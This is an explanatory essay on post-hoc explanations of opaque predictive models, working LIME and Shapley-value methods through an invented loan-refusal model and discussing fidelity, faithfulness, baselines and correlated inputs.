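# Post-hoc explanations of opaque models and the case for inherently interpretable ones

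## Opaque models, explanations made afterwards, and what counts as the real reason

A bank that refuses a loan because of a computer model's prediction can find reasons to give the applicant in two ways. It can read off the factors the model used, or it can run a second program that looks for factors that fit the model's answers. Either way the letter might read "recent missed payment, high debt", and the applicant cannot tell which method produced the reasons. But the two methods can give very different reasons. If most of the people a model refuses have low incomes, then "low income" fits the refusals well, even if the model was never given income figures.

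A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Such methods exist because many predictive models are opaque. People cannot follow how these models work, either because they are too complicated or because their owners keep them secret. The main alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which its designers constrain from the start so that people can follow its actual calculation.

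American credit rules require lenders to give the factors the model used when they refuse credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". On a plain reading, a list that merely fits the outcome fails that requirement, however sensible it looks. The bureau also issued a circular in 2022 on refusal notices where lenders use complex algorithms, but withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The quoted wording comes from the commentary, which is a separate text.

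### The loan example

A predictive model takes facts about a case (its inputs) and returns a number (its score). In lending, the score is often an estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. A training algorithm usually fits the model's formula to records of past borrowers. Someone at the bank must then choose the threshold score at which to start refusing applicants.

Here is an invented model small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. A is a recent missed payment, B is high debt, and C is less than two years at the current address.

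Predicted default risk = 0.10 + 0.30·A·B + 0.20·C

The bank refuses anyone whose risk is 0.50 or more. The product A·B equals 1 only when A and B are both 1, so a missed payment and high debt together add 0.30 to the risk, but either one alone adds nothing. A short stay at the address adds 0.20 whatever the other two inputs are.

| A: missed payment | B: high debt | C: under two years at address | Predicted risk | Decision |
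|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | lend |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | lend |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | lend |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | lend |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | lend |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | refuse |

The applicant in the example has A = B = C = 1. Her risk is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60, and the bank turns her down.

Outsiders would not see the formula of a real opaque model. This one is shown so that anyone can check an explanation against it. Even with the formula visible, the "real reason" takes some care to state. The missed payment and the debt together added 0.30, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide that amount between them. It would therefore be wrong to tell her that either one added 0.30 by itself.

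### Too complicated, or secret

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to understand from functions that are proprietary, though some models are both.

Gradient boosting produces models that are opaque because they are complex. The method adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds, each of which corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left. Anyone with the file can easily read a single tree, but nobody can hold the sum in mind, so publishing the model does not make it readable. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms. The American credit-scoring company FICO instead trains its credit models with logistic regression,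 which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and has cited interpretability as a motive, according to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be secret but not especially complicated. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if its owner released it.

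An outsider's options depend on why a model is opaque. If it is complicated but open, she knows its inputs and can run as many altered cases through it as she likes, but if it is secret, she may not be able to query it at all. Rudin also points out that vendors have a bad incentive to make a secret formula longer, because outsiders can reverse-engineer one that is short enough.

The article *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* adds technical illiteracy to the forms of opacity. This form depends more on the reader than on the model, and it may affect the person drafting a refusal letter as well as the applicant. In the Bank of England survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technologies they use, largely because other companies had built the models.

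### Explaining afterwards, or building a model people can read

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, from post-hoc interpretation, which concerns how the model behaved. Many post-hoc methods use only the model's behaviour. They feed the model altered cases, record the outputs and summarise the pattern.

A readable model makes the summary unnecessary. Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rely on such models wherever they perform as well as opaque ones, and sketches one for lending. It refuses a loan if the credit history is too short and includes a bad account, if there are at least four bad accounts, or if there is a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent accounts. Even if the model had hundreds of such conditions, a refused applicant would need to see only one that applied to her, and it would be a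 true and sufficient reason for the refusal.

The boundary between interpretable and opaque models is not always clear. Under Lipton's strictest test, a model is transparent if a person could work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. A deep decision tree, or a linear model with thousands of inputs, can do worse on that test than a compact neural network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified. Its example is attention, a set of weights inside language-processing models. Some researchers took these weights to show which words mattered to the model, but later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

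Some explanations made afterwards are true. Suppose the bank reruns the loan model for the same applicant with B set to 0. The risk falls to 0.30, so "with low debt you would have got the loan" is a fact about the model, no matter who computed it or when. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) makes this point about counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. It adds that each one gives a partial view that does not generalise to other cases. An explanation made afterwards therefore needs checking, but it is not necessarily wrong.

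### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

What to check is a separate matter, and here the literature has often run different properties together.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions agree with the outputs of the model it explains. Suppose somebody explains the loan model with the rule "refuse anyone with a recent missed payment and high debt". The rule matches the model's decision in seven of the table's eight rows. It fails for the person with both problems who has stayed put for two years or more, whom the model accepts at 0.40. If every row counts equally, the rule's fidelity is 87.5%. If hardly any of the bank's real applicants fall in the failing row, its fidelity over those applicants will be higher, but it will still be wrong for the few who do.

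An explanation is faithful if it names the inputs and relations the model actually uses. The rule "refuse only when all three problems are present" matches all eight decisions but misdescribes the calculation, in which a short stay raises the risk on its own while the other two inputs count only as a pair. Rudin gives a higher-stakes example. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a second model could mimic the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that labels people high-risk because they are black. The second model would have good fidelity, but its rule would rely on race, which the original model did not use.

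Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake with COMPAS. It fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin says only that it is "entirely possible" that COMPAS does not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, and the question remains open because the formula is secret.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers about a text by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People do better at their task with this system because the more convincing highlights steer them towards the correct answers. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers, so an explanation can be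 useful without being faithful.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to evaluate its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They suggest the worst case may be a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful account of a defendant's risk score and takes it for the model's reasoning. Language models make the problem more common because they can produce fluent reasons on request. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers cannot see a model's decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on differing assumptions.

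### What the model calculated, what is true, and what is justified

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only what the model calculated. The applicant may also want to know whether the pattern behind the calculation holds in the real world, and whether the bank was justified in acting on it.

A medical case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues (2015) shows that an explanation can describe a model correctly without justifying decisions based on it. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" is a faithful account of what the model did, and it matches the records, in which asthmatic patients died less often. But they died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so the statement is badly misleading about asthma. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed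 urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept these patients' death rate low.

The same goes for input C in the loan example. We can calculate from the formula that it added 0.20 to the applicant's risk, but we need evidence about borrowers to know whether people who have moved recently default more often. Even if they do, the move itself may not be the cause. The formula also doesn't determine whether a bank ought to hold a recent move against anyone, which is a question of law and fairness.

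The American commentary requires the lender to disclose the factors that actually counted against an applicant, even where their link to creditworthiness may be unclear to her. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice may list only "length of residence". This tells her little, but she cannot dispute the use of her address history until she knows that the bank used it. A plausible letter about her income would instead lead her to dispute something that played no part in the decision.

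### Where the explanation tools came from

Faithfulness was rarely a problem for the first explanation systems. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections and suggesting treatments, ran on if-then rules written by people. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes how a doctor could ask "Why" the program needed a piece of information or "How" it had reached a conclusion, and the program would display the rules it was running.

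MYCIN fell short on justification. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, cites a MYCIN rule that an infection in a patient who lives in the San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. The program could show the rule, but it had no information about why living there mattered (a fungus in the local soil causes the disease). Doctors wanted more than this. In a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for such systems, which the review takes from Moore and Swartout (1988), explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. Moore and Swartout used the term "recap as explanation" myth for the belief that replaying a program's steps is enough.

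*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, contrasts early AI systems, which could supply a trace of their inferences, with newer machine learning models, which perform well but are opaque. DARPA announced its programme in 2016 and launched it in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. The programme supported changes to neural networks that would make their internal features easier to explain, models with a readable structure, and what it called model induction, which means experimenting on any model from outside to infer an approximate, explainable one. Gunning and Aha's example of model induction is LIME, a 2016 method by Ribeiro and colleagues that fits a simple model around a single prediction.

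Software made these methods easy to apply. IBM released a toolkit with ten explanation methods in 2019 (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, *AI Explainability 360*, 2021). *ExplainBench* (2025) lists other toolkits from Microsoft, Facebook and Seldon, and criticizes the common libraries for not enforcing a consistent way to evaluate the explanations they produce.

Banks and insurers adopted the tools anyway. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of firms already using AI applied some explanation method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs overall, and Shapley values (64%), which divide a single prediction among its inputs. A year later, *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, listed inaccuracy, instability and the risk of misleading explanations among the limitations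 of existing techniques.

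## Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME, which Gunning and Aha used as their example of model induction, is simple enough to work through by hand on the loan example. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. LIME fits a simple model to that neighbourhood, called a local surrogate, and offers the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation. By January 2025 the original paper had 21,343 citations, according to a survey of LIME's many variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), *Which LIME should I trust?*

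### From one applicant to a list of weights

The procedure has five steps.

1. Make perturbations, which are altered copies of the case. In a table of data, LIME draws new values for some inputs. In a text it removes words, and in an image it greys out patches.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
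4. Fit a linear model to the scores, so that errors on close copies cost more than errors on distant ones. Allow it only a few inputs.
5. Report the linear model's coefficients, largest first.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a search for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, x is the case to explain, and g is the surrogate, which comes from a chosen family of simple models, usually linear ones. The function πₓ measures closeness to x. For a perturbed copy z it equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. L is the surrogate's error, the sum of the squared differences between f and g on the copies, each multiplied by the copy's weight. Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text and images it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K inputs and infinite if it uses more. Finding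 the best K inputs exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

The surrogate doesn't have to use the same inputs as the model. It usually uses yes-or-no facts that a person can understand, such as whether a word is present or whether an income falls in the same range as the applicant's. Relying on such facts limits what the surrogate can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image patches can explain that label, because the tone is in all of them.

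The method can catch serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words have nothing to do with either topic, so even imprecise coefficients are enough to reveal the fault. Explanations in a refusal letter need to be more precise, because the order and size of the reasons matter too.

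### LIME on the loan example

The loan model has only eight possible cases, so there is no need to sample. Suppose first that all eight count equally. The best linear fit to the model's risks is

Surrogate risk = 0.025 + 0.15·A + 0.15·B + 0.20·C

For the refused applicant this gives 0.525, while the model gives 0.60. The surrogate is off by 0.075 on all eight rows, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce the product A·B. The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect fit scores 1, and a surrogate no better than the average scores 0. Here R² is about 0.79. At the bank's threshold of 0.50, the surrogate matches the model's decision on all eight rows, so its fidelity measured by decisions is 100%.

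If the weighting is narrowed until only the applicant's own case and the three cases one change away matter, the coefficients for the missed payment and the debt double.

| Weighting | A: missed payment | B: high debt | C: short stay | Intercept | Surrogate's risk for the applicant | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases equal | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.525 | 0.79 |
| LIME's default width | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.545 | 0.82 |
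| Only cases one change away | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The middle row uses the default in the LIME software's documentation, 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 1.30 here. (The software divides by 2σ² where the original formula has σ², so each changed input multiplies a copy's weight by about 0.74.) Once a copy with one changed input counts for less than half as much as the applicant's own case, the order of the reasons flips, and her letter would lead with the missed payment and the debt instead of the short stay at her address, even though the model is the same.

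I would not call either ranking simply wrong, if the reader knows what was compared: that is the trouble with a bare list.

 

The narrow surrogate correctly predicts the effect of single changes. If her debt were low and nothing else changed, her risk would fall by 0.30. But a reader who adds the coefficients for payment and debt will conclude that the two together contributed 0.60, when they contributed 0.30. The same surrogate gives a person with none of the three problems an impossible risk of −0.20. Its R² of 1.00 measures fit only on the four cases it was fitted to, so a higher R² does not prove that one width is better than another.

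### The choices, and how each goes wrong

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the linear model fits and showing the user the result. The software returns R² and the surrogate's prediction for the case, and anyone judging a LIME explanation should ask for both. A gap between the two models' predictions, such as 0.525 against 0.60, is an early warning of a poor fit. LIME's remaining problems come from its settings.

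By default, LIME draws perturbed numerical inputs around the average of the data, and around the applicant only if the user switches that option on. It draws yes-or-no inputs at the rate at which they occur in the training data. In the loan example, with no weighting by closeness, the coefficient on the missed payment then equals 0.30 times the share of sampled cases with high debt. If 20% of the bank's borrowers have high debt, the coefficient is 0.06. The applicant's missed payment now looks trivial because most other borrowers owe less, even though her own debt hasn't changed.

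LIME also draws each feature independently of the others, so it produces cases that cannot exist, such as a borrower with three missed payments this year and none in the past five years. It still fits the surrogate to the model's outputs for these cases, even though the training data may have contained nothing like them.

Sampling only realistic cases can also produce a misleading explanation. Suppose the bank also records whether a borrower has seen a debt adviser, and the borrowers who have are exactly those with both a missed payment and high debt. The model ignores this record. If LIME sampled only realistic cases, the best linear surrogate would give the adviser visit a weight of 0.30 and give the missed payment and high debt weights of zero. It would fit perfectly but explain the decision mainly by an input the model never uses.

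The kernel width sets how large a neighbourhood the simple model is fitted to. A wide kernel averages over people unlike the applicant. A very narrow one leaves few samples with much weight, and the software's ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero, can then outweigh the data. The default is fairly wide. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue that it is not truly local for any model with two or more inputs.

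The bank can choose how many inputs to report, and the software's default is up to ten. If the bank asks for one reason under equal weighting, it gets the short stay, and the letter leaves out the payment and the debt. If it asks for two, the payment and the debt tie for second place, and sampling noise determines which one the letter includes.

The default number of samples is 5,000. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation using this many took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. More samples reduce the variation between runs but don't correct the errors above. With unlimited samples and equal weights, the loan surrogate still predicts 0.525.

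### What the coefficients settle on

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically where LIME's coefficients end up as the number of samples grows. They analysed the default version for tables, which cuts each numerical input into four bins holding a quarter of the data each. With a wide kernel, the coefficient for an input approaches

p/(p − 1) × (average output in the applicant's bin − average output overall)

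where p is the number of bins and both averages run over the perturbed samples. Their theorem concerns numerical inputs, but a yes-or-no input with equally common values behaves like one with two bins. Across the eight rows of the loan table the average risk is 0.275. Across the four rows with a missed payment it is 0.35. Twice the difference is 0.15, the coefficient found above.

A wide-kernel coefficient compares group averages, so it can mislead someone whose own situation differs from the group's. For example, an applicant whose only problem is a missed payment has a risk of 0.10 with or without it. Equal weighting still gives the missed payment a coefficient of 0.15, and the default width gives about 0.13. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same kind of artefact in decision trees. They trained a tree on a function that was flat except for one bump, and LIME gave an input a large coefficient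 at points far from the bump, only because those points fell in the same bin as the bump along that input. They expect such artefacts to be less visible when there are many inputs. Their result extends to random forests, and since gradient boosting also adds up trees, it probably matters for the models lenders use.

Some of the findings favour LIME. If the model is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own. An input the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The proof of this second result assumes that the inputs are drawn independently, which is why the debt adviser could appear in the explanation under realistic sampling. In an earlier experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limited to ten words per prediction, and LIME recovered over 90% of the words the models used.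 This is good evidence that LIME finds the right inputs in simple models, but weak evidence that it gets the order and size of their effects right, since all three loan surrogates in the table would score 100% on the same test.

The number of bins can hide an input's influence. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten inputs at a point in the middle of the data, first with four bins per input and then with five. With five, all the explanation's coefficients dropped to nearly zero. The point then falls in the middle bin, whose average equals the average of the other bins, so the difference between them vanishes however heavily the model relies on the input. An applicant with a middling income could be told that income played no part in the decision just because of the number of bins.

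Kernel width can change even the sign of a coefficient, as Garreau and von Luxburg showed on a model of wine quality. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), used a simplified version of LIME to show that width can also bring a relevant input's coefficient close to zero. The model was 10 times the first input minus 10 times the second. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, but at 0.53 the second was close to zero. They later found that width cannot cancel a relevant input of a linear model under LIME's default settings, so the earlier example is a warning about customised versions.

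### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Most repairs change either the sampling or the surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues changed both in HF-LIME. It draws samples directly from a ball around the case, whereas LIME draws widely and then gives distant samples less weight. Its surrogate is made of straight segments that can change slope at chosen points, and it can include interactions between inputs. They tested it on five datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease) with three kinds of opaque model and six kernel widths. On average, its error was 64.8% lower than LIME's.

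Much of that gain seems to come from the sampling. An earlier method, LEMON, samples from the same ball but fits an ordinary linear surrogate. Its error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. On the credit data, with a neural network and the default width, the typical errors in predicted probability were 0.650 for LIME, 0.321 for LEMON and 0.308 for HF-LIME. An error of 0.308 could lower the loan applicant's predicted risk from 0.60 to about 0.29, well below the bank's threshold for refusal. Shrestha and colleagues also drew their test cases from the ball, which probably favours the two methods that train on it.

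Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, kept the perturbations but replaced the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. Their method starts with an ordinary decision tree, replaces its yes-or-no splits with gradual ones, and trains these to match the opaque model's outputs more closely. The opaque model in their experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the local R² on all eight datasets, and their results for GLIME, a 2023 variant that keeps a linear surrogate but samples differently.

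| Dataset | LIME, linear | GLIME, linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
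| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |

The California Housing results are the most dramatic in the table, but they aren't typical. The linear surrogate misses most of the network's nearby behavior there, while the neural tree captures nearly all of it. Plain LIME beats the neural tree on Ames Housing, and GLIME beats it on Breast Cancer. GLIME also beats the ordinary decision tree on six of the eight datasets, so a linear surrogate with better samples can do better than a more flexible one. No method in the table gets above 0.6 on Wine or Digits. A lender cannot tell from these averages how well a surrogate will fit its own model, so it has to measure the fit for that model and the case at hand.

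### What a more flexible surrogate gives up

A linear surrogate is easy to read because it gives each input one number that doesn't depend on the other inputs. This is also why it fails on the loan model. A surrogate that allows products of inputs could recover 0.10 + 0.30·A·B + 0.20·C exactly, but it would have no single number for the missed payment, and the reader would have to understand that a missed payment counts only alongside high debt. That is easy with three inputs, but with a dozen overlapping conditions the surrogate itself becomes hard to understand.

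Shrestha and colleagues assert that their surrogate is about as interpretable as linear regression, but did not test this on readers. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a person can still trace a path through a neural tree from root to leaf. But soft splits send each case partly down several paths, rather than down one as in an ordinary tree, so the traced path only approximates the calculation. Their explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets, most of all on Digits.

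Both methods can reduce the surrogate to one number per input, producing the familiar ranked list. The R² of 0.960 on California Housing was measured for the whole neural tree. Nobody has measured how well a list of importances taken from the tree matches the model, so if the applicant receives only that list, the lender should not cite the tree's score to support it.

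## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

At its default width, LIME's surrogate gives the refused applicant a risk of 0.545, while the model gave her 0.60, so the reasons LIME lists leave part of her risk unaccounted for. Shapley values split the whole difference between her score and a reference score among the inputs, using a rule invented for sharing money.

### Sharing out a joint gain

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Suppose Ann and Bo earn nothing separately but 30 euros together, and Cy earns 20 regardless of who else is there. The three arrive one at a time, and each is paid the amount their arrival adds to the total. Ann gets 30 if Bo is already there and nothing if he isn't. Since the order is arbitrary, each person's share is their average payment over all six possible orders. Ann comes after Bo in three of them, so her share is 15. Bo's is also 15,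 and Cy's is 20.

For n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S without player i, and v(S) is what that group earns by itself. The factorials give the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
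- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined into one, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

Additivity is the hardest Shapley axiom to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and dummy.

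The proof also takes v as given. For three people at work, v is what they earn, but somebody has to choose v for a predictive model. Most of the arguments below are about that choice.

### From players to inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the inputs as players in a game and the prediction as the payout. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one number per input. They argued that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties. The numbers add up to the prediction (local accuracy), an absent input gets zero (missingness), and if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much to every combination of other inputs, that input's number does not fall (consistency).

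*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that the three properties do not determine a unique division. Always adding the inputs in one fixed order also satisfies them. For the loan applicant, the order A, B, C would give the missed payment 0, the debt 0.30 and the short stay 0.20. Dividing the joint 0.30 equally between payment and debt requires symmetry, which is a convention about fair shares.

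The loan model cannot run with the debt field blank, so calculating a prediction from only some of the inputs requires filling in the others. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S), the value for a set of inputs S, as the model's average output over cases that share the applicant's values for those inputs. That average is hard to compute, so they approximated it by filling in the missing values as if the inputs were independent.

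Their general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights. It picks a set of inputs, keeps the applicant's values for those, fills in the others from background data, and records the model's average output. After doing this for many sets it fits a linear model. With M inputs in all, a set of size s gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match both the reference score and the actual prediction.

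With three inputs, the six sets between the empty set and the full set all have a weight of 1/3. With someone who has none of the three problems as the baseline, the result is 0.10 + 0.15·A + 0.15·B + 0.20·C, which gives the applicant exactly 0.60. LIME with equal weights gave the same three coefficients but an intercept of 0.025. The coefficients agree only because the loan model's interaction involves two inputs. If the 0.30 required all three problems at once, equal weighting would assign 0.075 of it to each, while each Shapley value would be 0.10.

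Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so KernelSHAP usually runs on a sample of them. More computation can reduce the resulting sampling error, but not any error from treating the inputs as independent.

### Compared with whom?

The reference case or population is called the baseline, and the reasons given to the applicant depend on it. The last row of the table averages over the eight possible cases, weighting each equally.

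| Baseline | Baseline's risk | A: missed payment | B: high debt | C: short stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = B = C = 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| A = 1, B = C = 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average of all eight cases | 0.275 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.10 |

When she is compared with someone who has none of these problems, the contributions sum to 0.50, and her short stay contributes the most. Yet changing the input with the largest contribution would not lower her risk the most. Removing only her short stay would lower it by 0.20, while removing only her missed payment would lower it by 0.30. The Shapley value of the missed payment is an average that includes orders in which the payment is added before the debt. The payment adds nothing in those orders, even though her debt is in fact high.

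Kumar and colleagues give an example in which acting on an input's contribution lowers the score. A model's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x averages 0 with a variance of 1, so the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the contribution of x is +2. She may conclude that a higher x would raise her score, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it.

The second row of the table compares the applicant with someone who also missed a payment. The applicant's score is still 0.60 and the baseline's is still 0.10, but the missed payment now contributes nothing and the debt contributes the most. In the third row, the missed payment and the debt tie for the largest contribution. No case in the loan table has that row's baseline risk of 0.275. Kumar and colleagues object to averages as baselines because people usually want to know why they got one outcome rather than another they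 could have had.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the choice of baseline useful. For a refused borrower, they suggest a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, so that all the credit goes to things she can. If she cannot change her time at the address, the baseline becomes A = B = 0, C = 1, and the contributions are 0.15, 0.15 and 0. This is reasonable as advice, but as a statement of reasons it leaves out an input that added 0.20 to her risk. A lender could also pick this baseline on purpose to avoid mentioning address history, so a list of contributions is nearly impossible to interpret without its baseline.

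### Breaking or keeping correlations

Drawing the missing inputs from a population raises another problem when inputs are correlated. One option is to draw them regardless of the known inputs, which breaks the correlations and gives what are called marginal or interventional Shapley values. The other is to draw them only from people who share the known values, which keeps the correlations and gives conditional or observational Shapley values.

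In the LIME example, the debt adviser's clients are exactly the borrowers with both a missed payment and high debt. The loan model ignores adviser visits. A second model could use the visit in place of the product A·B and still give every real borrower the same risk as the first. If the eight combinations of A, B and C are equally common, the applicant's contributions are as follows.

| Method and model | A | B | C | Adviser visit |
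|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking correlations, original model | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Breaking correlations, second model | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Keeping correlations, either model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

If the method keeps correlations, it ranks a visit as the leading reason for the refusal, even though the original model never uses that visit. The visit gets credit because knowing about it is enough to infer both the missed payment and the debt.

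Breaking correlations avoids this, but like LIME's default sampling, it runs the models on people who cannot exist, such as someone who saw an adviser without having either problem. The original model and the second one disagree only about such people, which is why their explanations differ. Both explanations are easy to defend in this small example, but a complicated model's outputs for impossible people may be close to arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues add that a developer can use this to deceive people, by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the artificial cases KernelSHAP feeds it.

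They call the choice a catch-22, since keeping correlations causes problems beyond crediting unused inputs. The method requires an estimate of how every subset of inputs relates to the rest, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious estimate can fail badly. If each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, as an exact income often is, then fixing any one of them leaves only her own record, and all the inputs get equal credit whatever the model does. In their test on 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used three of ten inputs, but the correlation-keeping method also credited the other seven. The contributions also depend on which inputs the explanation includes. If the bank deletes the adviser column from the explanation, the contributions of payment and debt rise from 0.05 to 0.1125 each, though the model hasn't changed.

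Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that breaking correlations is right in principle. They reasoned that the aim is to explain how inputs affect a program's output, and anyone can set those inputs independently, even when the facts they represent are correlated. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was correct but their definition was not, so attempts to "improve" SHAP by approximating the definition more closely made it worse.

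Janzing and colleagues also answered Sundararajan and Najmi's complaint that two inputs can receive unequal credit even when their values are equal and the model simply adds them. They replied that the value further from its own average does more to explain why the prediction is unusual. That seems right, at least if the average is the chosen baseline.

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) replied to the critics in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, arguing that having two versions is not a flaw and that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by each method, and reset up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from the method that breaks correlations. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model that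 kind of Shapley value is exactly the effect of moving one input to its average. That equality does not carry over to models with interactions, as the earlier loan example shows.

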